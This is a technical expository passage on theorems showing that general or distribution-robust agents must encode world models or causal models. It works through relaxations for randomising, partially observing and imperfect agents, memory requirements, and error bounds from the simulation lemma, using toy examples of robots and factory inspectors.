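Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent must learn a model of the world to handle long and varied goals. This conflicts with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that the world is its own best model. As they summarise his view, an agent can produce all intelligent behaviour by continually sensing and acting, without learning explicit representations of the world. They accept that model-free agents have since done well across a wide range of tasks.

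The theorem is compatible with Brooks's view of how to build a robot. He objected to explicit internal representations, and the theorem allows an agent to have none, as long as information about the environment can be recovered from its choices. But the theorem counts against the idea that a general agent could avoid learning how its environment works. If a world is too complicated for anyone to learn its transition probabilities accurately, no training method can produce an agent that reliably achieves long goals of the kind the theorem covers in that world.

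But that conclusion depends on the word "now" in the proof's goals. The robot has to commit on its first move, before it can try the door. Brooks's advice to consult the world doesn't help, because the robot can see whether a door is open when it gets there but can't see how often it will open over the next ten tries. Suppose the robot could instead announce its choice whenever it liked. It could arrive knowing nothing, try the door 200 times, estimate how often it opens with a typical error of about 0.03, and then bet. Its success would show that it can learn quickly, not that it already had a model of the building.

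Which case matters more depends on whether an agent can risk experimenting. Richens and colleagues mention that an animal might have to succeed without repeated attempts because failing could kill it. They also expect that agents in worlds too complex to learn in advance will have to learn partly as they act, with their speed of learning limited by how fast they can interact with the world.

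## Agents that randomise, see only part of the world or fail at some goals

The theorem of Richens and colleagues covers agents that never choose at random, always see the full state of their environment and do well at every goal up to a given depth. Few trained agents meet all three conditions. Many common training methods produce policies that choose at random, robots rarely see everything around them, and even the agents that Richens and colleagues tested did poorly at some of those goals. Three results from 2026 relax these conditions, but each gives a weaker conclusion about the agent or needs a new assumption.

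### Agents that toss a coin

Suppose the corridor robot must bet on whether the left-hand door will open "at most k" or "more than k" times, and it tosses a coin to decide. Exactly one of these will happen, so the robot succeeds half the time for any k. Even the best possible robot can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so this robot's failure rate is at most 0.5, even though it has no information about the door.

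Cifuentes therefore has to assume a failure rate δ below one half. The original theorem holds even at a failure rate of 0.9 because an agent that can't randomise has to commit to one option, and on long goals the wrong option almost always fails.

With δ below one half, the agent must favour the better option whenever its chance of success exceeds 1/2 + δ/(2(1 − δ)). In one of Cifuentes's examples, the event has a probability of 0.35, there are 20 tries and δ is 0.2, so the agent must favour any option with a chance above 0.625. These include "more than 5", with a chance of 0.75, and "at most 8", with a chance of 0.76. At k = 6 and k = 7, the better option's chance is only about 0.6, so the agent may favour either option. The observer takes the last k at which the agent favours "more than k" or is indifferent, and divides it by 20, which gives an estimate of 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35.

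For m tries, which need a goal depth of 2m + 1, the general bound is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For a door that opens three times in ten, goals of depth 99 and a failure rate δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 if the agent randomises and 0.07 if it doesn't. When δ is 0.45, these limits rise to 0.20 and 0.09. As δ approaches one half, L grows without limit and the bound for agents that randomise becomes useless. The observer also needs to know how often such an agent picks each option, which may mean asking the same question many times.

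### Goals with a single "or"

The goals in the original proof are short in English but very long when written out. "At most three times in ten tries" covers 176 different sequences of results, and a bet between it and "more than three" joins all 1,024 possible sequences with "or". Cifuentes calls the number of sequences in a goal its *width*, and proves that goals of width 2 are enough for agents that don't randomise. The robot might have to choose between these two:

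- go left on the first move, and then find the left-hand door open r times in a row;
- go right on the first move, and then find the left-hand door shut s times in a row.

Richens and colleagues used runs like these in their experiment, but their proof didn't cover such runs. There are also far fewer width-2 goals. Ten tries of the door allow only about half a million pairs of sequences, and in general the number of width-2 goals grows exponentially with depth instead of doubly exponentially.

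The error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, where n is the length of the runs, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. An observer can learn more about imperfect agents from narrow goals because each extra success in a run multiplies the run's probability by P. The door that opens three times in ten is about 2.7 times as likely to open 14 times in a row as to stay shut 50 times in a row, but only 0.8 times as likely to open 15 times in a row. A robot with a failure rate of at most 0.1 has to get both choices right, so an observer who knows that limit can conclude that the door opens with a probability between 0.291 and 0.303. At almost the same depth, the original bound allows an error of 0.07.

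However, even a perfect robot has less than one chance in 20 million of achieving either of these goals, so nobody could check the robot's competence by watching how often it succeeds. That check is possible in the original bets because the better option always has a chance of at least one half. Assuming that the robot has a low failure rate on such goals amounts to assuming that it compares tiny probabilities carefully. For a perfect agent, the narrow goals also don't make the error shrink faster as m grows, since the wide ones already give an error of at most 1/m.

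### Success on average

Nayebi replaces the requirement that an agent do well at every goal with the requirement that its average failure rate, δ̄, be low. The average gives equal weight to every transition and every value of k in the bets between "at most k" and "more than k". The agent may also randomise.

The first step is a lemma about a single bet. Let w be the probability that the agent picks the worse option, and let d be the margin, the amount by which the better option's chance exceeds one half. The failure rate is then

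δ = w × 4d/(1 + 2d).

With ten tries of the door, "at most 3" has a chance of 0.65, so the margin is 0.15 and the failure rate is 0.46w, where w is the chance that the robot picks the worse option. A robot with a failure rate of 0.05 on this bet picks the worse option at most 11 per cent of the time. If the two options had chances of 0.51 and 0.49, it could pick the worse one every time and still have a failure rate of 0.04. So a low failure rate limits wrong bets only where the margin is reasonably large.

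Nayebi calls a bet clear if its margin is at least a chosen cut-off, γ. On a clear bet, w is at most δ/c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The lemma gives no useful bound for the other bets, but they all lie close to the average number of successes, and their share shrinks as the number of tries grows.

To get an estimate, the observer adds up the probabilities that the agent picks "more than k" over all values of k. For a perfect agent, this sum is the value of k at which it switches. The observer then subtracts one half and divides by the number of tries. Suppose a robot with ten tries picks "more than k" with probabilities 1, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 at k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and never picks it for larger k. The sum is 2.8, so the estimate is (2.8 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.23, even though the robot doesn't switch at a single value of k.

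Averaged over all transitions, the error is at most

t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

Here n is the number of tries. The first term comes from the unclear bets and the second from wrong choices on clear ones. With γ = 0.25, 100 tries and an average failure rate of 0.05, the terms are 0.173 and 0.075, about 0.25 in total. Longer goals reduce only the first term, which falls to 0.017 with 10,000 tries while the second stays at 0.075.

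This effect comes from averaging, not from a loose proof. Suppose the door opens 30 times in 100 but the robot believes it opens 35 times.

| Number of tries | Bets the robot gets wrong | Average failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 of 101 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 500 of 10,001 | 0.05 | Almost 1 |

If the goals are long enough, this robot cannot meet a guarantee that applies to every goal. It can still meet an average failure rate of 0.05 however long the goals are, because the wrong bets remain about a twentieth of the total.

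An average error of 0.075 may also be too large for the estimates to be informative. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of the next state add up to 1, so their average is 0.05. Someone who estimated every probability as zero, without observing the agent, would therefore have an average error of only 0.05. Nayebi's theorem applies to a much more realistic kind of agent than the original theorem does, but we can learn little from it about a large environment unless the agent's average regret is very low.

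### Agents that can't see where they are

Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomising agents still applies if the robot's camera breaks and shows the same grey image at the junction and at the dock. This is surprising, because such a robot can never tell whether it got through a door.

The goals don't penalise delay, so after its first move the robot can wander at random and do as well as it would with any other method. Sooner or later it will be at the junction and go left, and the door will then open with its usual probability, whether or not the robot knows where it is. Only the first decision matters, between "at most k" and "more than k", and to get it right the robot must know how often the door opens. It couldn't have learned this from its camera, so the knowledge would have to come from its designers or from earlier training.

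These goals refer to the robot's true position, so it can achieve one without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to what the agent *observes*. If the robot's broken camera shows only grey images, how often the door opens makes no difference to any such goal. It is still an open problem which probabilities one could recover from an agent that is good at goals about its observations.

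Goyal and Yadav assume that someone can reset the environment, which lets the observer recreate the same history and question the agent about it repeatedly. They show that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a model that predicts its observations. Accepting approximate resets adds a small, bounded error but greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

Nayebi instead changes the bets. Each bet is about a *test*, which is a fixed sequence of actions and a possible event in the observations that follow. The agent bets for or against the event, then carries out the actions. If its average regret is low, it must usually bet correctly on events whose probability is well above or below one half.

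An agent can choose perfectly on even-odds bets without knowing the exact chance of an event. Suppose a lamp is either on all day or off all day, and the robot hasn't seen it yet. Whether the chance of "on" is 0.6 or 0.9, the robot should bet on every event that happens if the lamp is on and against every other event. Nayebi uses an environment like this to prove that even perfect choices on even-odds bets can't always reveal the underlying probabilities.

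The remedy is to vary the odds. The agent chooses between winning if the event happens and winning a lottery with a known chance. If K lotteries have evenly spaced chances, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and an average failure rate of 0.01, this is 0.0225, which corresponds to an error of about 0.15. The lotteries play the same role as the washing owners' different thresholds for rain. Nayebi's proof uses the same link between average regret and squared error.

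### What a partly blind agent has to remember

An agent that can't see the whole state has to rely on its memory. Suppose the robot passes a notice at the dock each morning. On some mornings the notice says the left-hand door will work normally, which means it has a 0.8 chance of being open on each trip. On others it warns of repairs, and the chance is 0.1. Both kinds of morning look the same once the robot is back at the junction, so it has to remember the notice.

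If the robot's memory is also the same, it must bet the same way on both. If it picks "open" with probability x, it is wrong with probability 1 − x on normal mornings and x on repair mornings. These add up to 1, so no choice of x makes both small. Nayebi shows that when one of the two chances is at least γ above one half and the other is at least γ below it, the average failure rate on such a pair is at least c/2. With γ = 0.25, this lower bound is one third.

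How much the robot must remember then depends on how often the bet comes up. If bets like this make up a fifth of the evaluation, a robot that forgets every notice has an average failure rate of at least 0.067. A robot with an average failure rate of 0.05 must therefore remember some of the notices, but it could still confuse the two kinds of morning in up to three-quarters of those bets.

Wentworth's corrected version of the good regulator theorem has a similar conclusion, but it applies only to perfect decisions. Nayebi's theorem allows mistakes, but it covers only histories that call for opposite bets by a clear margin. For instance, the better side of an even-odds bet on whether a coin will land heads twice in a row is the same after one head in two flips as after five in ten, so the bet gives an agent no reason to remember which record it saw. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*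 (2026) examines the related question of what an agent must store when it isn't told which environment it is in.

### Distinctions that no goal tests

All these results depend on which goals the agent faces. As Nayebi remarks, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between things its goals never test. The robot with the broken camera doesn't need an estimate of how often the door opens if its goals are all about grey images, and the robot waiting to see the lamp doesn't need to distinguish a chance of 0.6 from one of 0.9 if all its bets are at even odds. Nayebi also proves a converse. If two agents face the same tests, store nothing unnecessary and have average regret close to zero, their memories encode the same distinctions, though they may label them differently.

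Even the full family of goals doesn't test *counterfactuals*, which concern what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes these from *interventions*, which concern what will happen if an agent acts in some way. A competent agent's choices can reveal the answers to questions about interventions, but Nayebi shows that they don't in general reveal the answers to questions about counterfactuals.

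Two buildings might each have a left and a right door, with each door open on half of all trips. In the first building, a single switch opens both doors or shuts both. In the second, the switch always opens one door and shuts the other. If a robot goes left and finds the door open, the right-hand door would also have been open in the first building but not in the second. The robot can try only one door per trip, though, so every goal has the same best chance of success in both buildings. A perfect robot could therefore make identical choices in both, and no observer could use those choices to tell the buildings apart.

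A manager investigating a late delivery might want to know what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, and could find out by looking at the wiring, but the robot doesn't need to know this. If each action always has the same result in a given state, knowing what each action leads to is also enough to work out what would have happened.

### Models of only some actions

An agent may also have no reason to learn about actions it would never sensibly take. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) adapts the original theorem to this case. An *intent* is the result an action is supposed to have, such as a block ending up in a robot's gripper. If the action reliably has that result in a given state, the state *affords* the action. For example, a state affords picking up a block if the gripper is next to it, but not if the gripper is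 across the room. A *partial world model* predicts results only for afforded actions.

The theorem allows the agent to fail at some goals, though it can't randomise. On any one goal, the agent's regret (here the plain difference in probability) exceeds a limit ζ with a probability of at most f, which must be below one half. After n tries, the error in the recovered probability is at least φ + ε with a probability of at most

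ρ<sup>nε</sup>/(1 − ρ), where φ = ½√((1 + ζ)/(n(1 − ζ))) and ρ = 2√(f(1 − f)).

For example, with 100 tries, a regret limit of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of exceeding that limit, the probability that the error is above about 0.105 is at most 3 per cent.

This error shrinks towards zero with more tries, whereas Nayebi's regret term does not, because Khetarpal and colleagues also assume that the agent fails at each goal independently of the others. Its failures are then scattered over the values of k, and the observer can average them out. But the robot that believes 35 in 100 instead of 30 gets a block of neighbouring bets wrong, all in the same direction, because a single false belief causes all of them. Independent failures seem more plausible for random slips than for mistaken beliefs, which are what an observer would most want to detect.

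A partial model can also make planning easier by leaving fewer actions to choose from. If a task needs one particular sequence of five actions, random search takes 10 billion attempts on average with 100 actions to choose from, but only 100,000 with ten. But if the shorter list leaves out an action the task needs, the search never succeeds. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the missing actions a small probability and describe a way to adjust it automatically. For sequences of five, the automatic method takes at most about 35 times as many attempts as the best possible setting.

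The experiment on partial models used a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together on a table. A large language model (a system trained to predict text) served as the world model and predicted how the blocks would be arranged after each action. In the "full" version, the search considered every action. In the "partial" version, the language model first listed the possible actions, following plain-English rules such as that a block can't move if something is on top of it. Each search was limited to four simulations, and the results are averages over four runs.

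| Task | Measure | Full model | Partial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 blocks | Steps to finish | More than 10 | 5 |
| 5 blocks | Steps to finish | More than 10 | 5 |
| 5 blocks | Reward when acting | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| 7 blocks | Reward when acting | −0.84 | 0.21 |

With three blocks, the full model never found a reward within its budget, while the partial model needed 2.75 simulations on average. The partial model didn't save computation, though, because listing the possible actions brought its calls to the language model to 43, compared with 40 for the full model. When a program supplied a correct list instead, the calls fell to 16 and the robot finished in two steps. With seven blocks, the partial model's reward varied a lot between runs, averaging 0.21 with a standard deviation of 0.62.

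These experiments test planning with a partial model, not the theorem's claim that one can recover such a model from an agent's choices. They measure rewards and search effort rather than predictive accuracy, so the improvement may come entirely from ignoring useless actions. In another trial with three blocks, Khetarpal and colleagues replaced the language model's predictions with the simulator's, which are never wrong. The robot still failed badly when the search budget was small, because the list of possible actions contained mistakes.

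## One goal in many changed environments

The theorem of Richens and colleagues keeps the corridor robot's building fixed and varies the robot's goal. Richens and Everitt (2024) had already studied the opposite case in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, where the goal stays the same and the environment changes. They proved that an agent that keeps doing well under a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate *causal model* of its environment. Such a model describes which variables affect which, which makes it possible to predict the effects of interfering with one of them.

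### Two factories with the same statistics

Suppose an inspector has to judge from a pulley's temperature whether the belt inside the machine is slipping. In one factory, nearby ovens heat some of the pulleys, and the heat softens the belts and makes them slip. In another factory, worn belts slip, and the friction heats the pulleys. In both factories, out of 100 machines, 30 have a hot pulley and a slipping belt, 10 have a hot pulley and a sound belt, 10 have a cool pulley and a slipping belt, and 50 have a cool pulley and a sound belt.

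The best policy in either factory is to say "slipping" when the pulley is hot, which is right for 80 machines in 100. Then the managers install heaters that keep every pulley hot, or fans that keep every pulley cool.

| Situation | Chance of slipping where heat causes slipping | Best answer | Chance of slipping where slipping causes heat | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change, hot pulley | 0.75 | Slipping | 0.75 | Slipping |
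| No change, cool pulley | 0.17 | Not slipping | 0.17 | Not slipping |
| Heaters on every machine | 0.75 | Slipping | 0.40 | Not slipping |
| Fans on every machine | 0.17 | Not slipping | 0.40 | Not slipping |

Once the heaters are on, an inspector who keeps to the old policy says "slipping" about every machine. That is still the best answer in the factory where heat causes slipping. In the factory where slipping causes heat, it is right 40 per cent of the time, while "not slipping" would be right 60 per cent of the time. The fans don't separate the two factories in this way, because the best answer with the fans on is the same in both.

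An agent could predict the original data perfectly and still not know which factory it was in. The share of machines that are both hot and slipping is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 in both factories, whether we multiply the chance of a hot pulley by the chance that its belt slips, or the chance of a slipping belt by the chance that it heats its pulley. The shares of the other three combinations are also the same in both factories. An agent that forecasts all four shares exactly has the best possible expected score under every proper scoring rule in either factory, and more data of the same kind can't improve that score. After the heaters arrive, its forecast of a 0.75 chance that a hot pulley's belt slips is still exact in one factory but too high by 0.35 in the other.

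For this reason, Richens and Everitt argue that training a system in one setting for use in others involves a hidden problem of causal discovery. Solving it with data from the original setting alone requires further assumptions about how the data arise. Data from a changed setting are sometimes enough, even if nobody checks the belts. For example, if engineers fit belts that never slip, the share of hot pulleys falls from 40 to 17 per cent in the factory where slipping causes heat, but stays at 40 per cent in the one where the ovens cause it. The heaters don't help distinguish the factories, because they make every pulley hot in both.

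### What the theorem assumes

Richens and Everitt describe a task with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of nodes joined by arrows from causes to effects. One node is the agent's decision and another is the agent's utility, the score it tries to maximise. In the inspector's diagram, an arrow runs either from temperature to slipping or from slipping to temperature. Another arrow runs from temperature to the decision, because the inspector can see the temperature. The utility is 1 if the inspector's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

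An *intervention* on one or more variables represents a distribution shift. A *local* intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables. For example, it might make every pulley hot, add five degrees to each, or swap hot and cool. The theorem also uses random mixtures of such interventions. Because the rules are local, one can describe a change without already knowing which way the causal arrows run. A non-local rule such as "make belts slip when the pulley is hot" would create a causal loop in a factory where slipping heats the pulleys.

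For every mixture of local interventions, σ, the agent's policy π<sub>σ</sub> must satisfy

E[U | π<sub>σ</sub>] ≥ E[U | best policy under σ] − δ.

Here δ is the regret itself, not a share of the best result. If the condition holds, an observer can use the agent's policies to derive a causal network in which each probability of a variable given its direct causes is within γ(δ) of its true value. The error limit γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

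The most restrictive assumption is that the agent's decision doesn't affect any of the variables that influence its utility. The inspector meets this condition because its answer has no effect on the belt. The corridor robot doesn't, because its actions change where it is. The best policy must also depend on the environment's probabilities. The network has to include every common cause of its variables, though the agent doesn't need to observe them all. The observer has to know the utility function and which variables exist. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, excluding finely tuned cases, such as one where a variable changes how widely the utility varies but never its average.

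The agent knows which change has occurred, but it can't retrain afterwards. Telling the agent about the change makes the conclusion stronger, because an agent that could cope with unannounced changes could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement. Any knowledge it needs for announced changes, it therefore also needs for unannounced ones. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To judge their risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

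The requirement is still very demanding, because the agent must handle interventions on every relevant variable, including hidden ones. No doctor is tested on nearly as wide a range of changes. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal some causal knowledge, but not the complete network.

### Recovering causes from the inspector's answers

Suppose an observer can hear the inspector's answers but can't see the belts. The heaters are on, and the inspector says "slipping". The managers fit some machines with new belts that never slip, and tell the inspector what share of the machines have them but not which ones. If heat causes slipping, the chance that a given belt slips is 0.75 times the share of old belts. The inspector therefore switches to "not slipping" when the new belts reach a third of the total. The observer divides 0.5 by the remaining two-thirds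 and gets 0.75, the chance that an old belt slips when the heaters are on.

If slipping causes heat, the inspector says "not slipping" from the start, so the managers instead fit belts that always slip. The inspector's answer changes when these belts make up a sixth of the total, which gives the old belts a 0.40 probability of slipping. The answer changes at the same fraction if the managers use fans instead of heaters, so the observer can conclude that temperature doesn't affect slipping.

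To test for a causal arrow in the other direction, from slipping to heat, the managers remove the heaters and fans and give every machine either a belt that always slips or one that never does. Where slipping causes heat, an inspector who sees a hot pulley says "slipping" once more than 18 per cent of the belts are the slipping kind. An inspector who sees a cool pulley says it once more than 77 per cent are. From these two thresholds, the managers can calculate that a pulley is hot with probability 0.75 if its belt slips and 0.17 if it doesn't. Where the ovens heat the pulleys, temperature gives no information about slipping in this test, so both thresholds are 50 per cent.

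The proof applies the same method to larger networks. It starts with the variables that directly affect utility and works backwards, holding all but one variable fixed to find out which others change its probabilities. *Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* gives the intuition that an agent has to know how the direct causes of utility affect it, then how their causes affect them, and so on, to control its utility despite disturbances.

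An imperfect inspector may switch too early or too late. With a regret of up to 0.05, the estimate of 0.75 could fall between 0.71 and 0.79, and with a regret of up to 0.10, between 0.68 and 0.83. Trying more mixtures doesn't narrow these ranges. With the corridor robot, an observer could compensate for a high failure rate by using deeper goals, but the inspector makes only one decision. An observer may also miss weak causes. If heat raised the chance of slipping only from 0.40 to 0.42, an observer couldn't detect the difference from the choices of an inspector with a regret of up to 0.05.

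Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables and a decision between two options. The simulated agents observed nothing before deciding, and the observer knew only the utility function, the names of the variables and the agents' policies under each shift. The algorithm picks mixtures at random and counts how often the agent makes each choice. In the factory, 1,000 random mixtures would give an estimate of 0.75 with a typical sampling error of about 0.02. Richens and Everitt compared the errors in the recovered arrows and probabilities with those from random guessing, for a range of regret limits. The experiment shows that the procedure can be carried out in very small environments, but it isn't evidence that any trained system meets the regret limits, because these agents met them by design.

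### Decisions that change the environment

Most agents affect the things they care about. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove that robust agents must have learned a causal model in this case too. Their workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), illustrates the problem with an AI system that controls a garden sprinkler. The system gets a reward for wet grass and a penalty for using water. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and rain also wets the grass.

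The algorithm fixes the variables through which the decision acts. In one small example, the decision D affects a variable B, B may affect a variable A, and the agent scores 1 if D matches A. Once the observer sets B to 0, the decision can no longer affect A, and the agent is in the same position as the inspector. It chooses 0 until the observer forces A to 1 in more than two-sevenths of cases, which implies that A would otherwise be 0 with probability 0.7. When the observer sets B to 1, the same method gives a probability of 0.1 that A is 0, so B must affect A.

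However, the observer must already know how the decision affects the variables immediately downstream. In the garden, this means knowing how the sprinkler and the rain wet the grass. The algorithm can then recover how rain depends on the month, but it does not recover the immediate effects of actions, which are a large part of what a world model should contain.

This is less of a problem when an agent makes decisions in sequence. Ceriscioli and Mohan treat the agent's previous action as another variable and observe how it chooses now. They can then recover how the previous action affected the present state, and so the transition probabilities. The observer still needs to know any effects that occur within a single time step, and the environment's rules must not change over time. Otherwise, an observer might conclude from two days in the rainy season, when the soil is already saturated, that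 irrigation never affects soil moisture.

The algorithm also requires an agent that is optimal under every shift, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. But one such agent can be enough, because the model recovered from it can supply the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

### When nobody tells the agent what has changed

A delivery rover in a new city may find that it handles differently without knowing why. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) shows how an agent that already has a causal model could plan in this situation. The agent assigns a probability to every combination of current state and possible change, and updates these probabilities after each observation. The paper proves that this approach preserves the mathematical structure that standard planning methods rely on.

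*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* examines what a successful agent must have stored, regardless of how it plans. Its test environment, ForkWorld, is a corridor that leads to a fork with an upper and a lower arm. The agent's goal is to reach the end of one of the arms. In one version, the "up" and "down" controls work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent sees its position and its goal but not which version it is in.

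The paper's first theorem concerns any state that good agents reach in both versions of an environment, where the best actions in one version are clearly worse in the other. If an agent is nearly optimal in both versions, its memory on reaching that state must differ between them. The total variation distance between the two distributions of memories is at least

1 − η<sub>1</sub> − η<sub>2</sub>, where η = ε/(ργ<sup>t</sup>g).

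Each version has its own η. In this formula, ε is the agent's regret, ρ is a lower limit on the probability of reaching the state at time t, γ is the discount factor and g is the gap in value between good and bad actions. The distance is 0 if the memories have the same distribution in both versions and 1 if the memory always identifies the version. For example, if the agent is certain to reach the fork at the fifth step, γ is 0.99 and the gap is 0.5, then the distance must be at least 0.79 for a regret of 0.05. The minimum falls to 0.16 for a regret of 0.2, and there is no minimum for a regret of 0.25. The agent can use the same memory in versions that never require different actions.

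The experiment trained each type of agent eight times for 5,000 episodes. Recurrent agents use a network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. The third column shows how often a simple classifier could identify the version from the agent's internal state after the agent had tried an arm and returned to the fork. The last two columns show how often a decoder mispredicted the next position at the fork.

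| Agent | Success rate | Version identified | Error using memory | Error ignoring memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Remembers the last three steps | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, sees positions | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, sees positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

When the agents first arrived at the fork, the classifier was right only 48 per cent of the time, because nothing in the corridor reveals the version. The theorem requires an agent to do nearly as well as one that knows the version, which would go straight to the correct arm. An agent that starts without that information cannot do this in both versions, so the experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it.

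The success rates also reflect difficulties in training. An agent with no memory could succeed half the time by always pressing the same button, but the trained one succeeded only 19 per cent of the time. Among agents that knew the version, the recurrent one succeeded only 78 per cent of the time, while the one with no memory always succeeded.

An agent can remember which version it is in without knowing how that version works. A memory containing only the letter A or B would satisfy the first theorem. A second theorem adds two conditions under which someone could decode the local dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the agent's current state. First, there must be "probe" goals for which the value of an action equals the expected value of some feature of the next state, such as whether the agent has moved up. Second, it must be possible to calculate those values from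 the memory for every action, to within an error of ε<sub>val</sub>. The decoded model then gives the expected value of each feature to within 2(ε<sub>val</sub> + ε<sub>span</sub>), where ε<sub>span</sub> measures the mismatch between the probe goals and the features. If ε<sub>val</sub> is 0.02 and ε<sub>span</sub> is 0.01, the limit is 0.06.

These probes cover only one step, and over one step an agent's choices alone would reveal no transition probabilities. The probes work because the memory must contain the *value* of every action, including those the agent would never choose. But a memory from which one can calculate all these values already contains predictions of the next state, so the second theorem assumes much more about prediction than the first does.

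### Why more goals can't replace more environments

Suppose the inspector works only in the unchanged factory but has to pursue every possible goal there. On some days the goal is to bet on the belts at various odds, and on others it is to guess the temperature with the gauge covered. The best choice always depends on the same four probabilities, which are identical in both factories. A perfect inspector could therefore behave the same way in both, and its behavior would not reveal which way the arrow runs, however varied its goals, whereas installing the heaters was enough to tell the two factories apart.

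This changes if the agent can operate the heaters and see the belts. "Turn on the heater and then find the belt slipping at most k times in ten" is then an ordinary goal in a fixed environment, and the agent's choices can show whether the chance is 0.75 or 0.40. An agent therefore has to learn what its own actions do to achieve varied goals, and if its environment also varies, it has to learn about changes it can't make. The corridor robot may know that the left-hand door opens eight times in ten without knowing whether that depends on the wind, so it can achieve any goal in ordinary weather and still make bad choices in a storm.

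Richens and Everitt show that, for decisions that don't affect the environment, robustness to every change in one task provides enough information to work out the best policy for any other task that depends on the same variables. They also prove that a slightly inaccurate causal model is good enough to find policies with low regret, and that this regret grows in proportion to the model's error. So an observer who had learned what causes what in the factory from the inspector's answers could work out how to bet on temperature, even if the inspector had never made such a bet.

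But an agent with one goal has to learn only about the variables that matter to that goal. If hot pulleys also fade the paint on the machines, the inspector can give the best answer under every change without knowing about the fading. It would have to learn about the paint only if it had a goal that depended on the paint.

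## Why accurate prediction does not guarantee success

The inspector's good choices showed what it must have known about the factory, but good predictions do not guarantee that an agent relying on them will choose well. As with the corridor robot, more accurate estimates can lead to a worse choice. Suppose a robot has two actions, with true success chances of 0.52 and 0.48, and picks the one with the higher estimated chance. It will pick the worse action if its model estimates the chances at 0.49 and 0.51, and the better action if its model estimates them at 0.90 and 0.10, even though the second pair of estimates is much less accurate.

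The more accurate model still has an advantage, because it limits the robot's possible loss more tightly. If neither estimate is off by more than e, the action that looks better can't be worse by more than 2e. The first model is off by 0.03, so the limit is 0.06, and the actual loss is 0.04. The second is off by 0.38, so the limit is 0.76, and the robot was lucky to lose nothing. For a single decision, accurate prediction guarantees a choice that is close to the best, though not always the best. The guarantee gets weaker when decisions have lasting consequences.

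### How errors build up over time

The standard result on this is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. It compares the value of a policy in the real environment with its value in a model. The value, V, is the expected total of all future rewards, discounted by γ, with each reward between 0 and 1. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma, every policy satisfies

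|V − V̂| ≤ ε<sub>R</sub>/(1 − γ) + γε<sub>T</sub>/(2(1 − γ)²).

Here V̂ is the policy's value in the model and ε<sub>R</sub> is the largest error in the predicted rewards. Each starting state has a total error, which is the sum of the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities of the next state, and ε<sub>T</sub> is the largest of these totals. A model that wrongly moves one percentage point of probability from one next state to another has an ε<sub>T</sub> of 0.02.

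The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead, and also the highest value any policy can have. The second term contains its square, which grows from 100 to 10,000 when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The table shows the bound for a model with perfect reward predictions and an ε<sub>T</sub> of 0.02.

| γ | Highest possible value | 1/(1 − γ)² | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
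|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10,000 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

In the last row, the lemma allows an error nearly ten times as large as the highest possible value, so it gives no information. Lobel and Parr explain that the usual proof counts a fresh error of the same size at every step. With one percentage point misplaced per step, the errors would add up to the whole of the probability after 100 steps and to twice the whole after 200. They instead follow the overlap between the model's distribution of states and the true one, which is still at least 0.99<sup>t</sup> after t steps. This gives

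|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε<sub>R</sub>)/(1 − γ(1 − ε<sub>T</sub>/2)).

They also describe an environment and a model that differ by exactly this amount, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

An agent that plans with a model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue another. Lobel and Parr show that its loss is at most twice the error in value. Suppose a robot must choose between two chargers, each of which gives it one unit of charge per step until the plug slips out, and nothing after that. The left-hand plug never slips, while the right-hand plug slips with probability 1.9 per cent at each step. In the robot's model, the probability is 1 per cent for the left-hand plug and 0.9 per cent for the right-hand plug, so the robot chooses the right-hand charger. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, it gets a value of 8.5 instead of 10. With γ at 0.99, it gets 35 instead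 of 100, even though neither estimate is off by more than one percentage point.

Errors about rewards matter much less than errors about transitions. When γ is 0.99, an ε<sub>R</sub> of 0.02 adds at most 2 to the error in value, while an ε<sub>T</sub> of the same size adds up to 99 in the original lemma. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out this difference.

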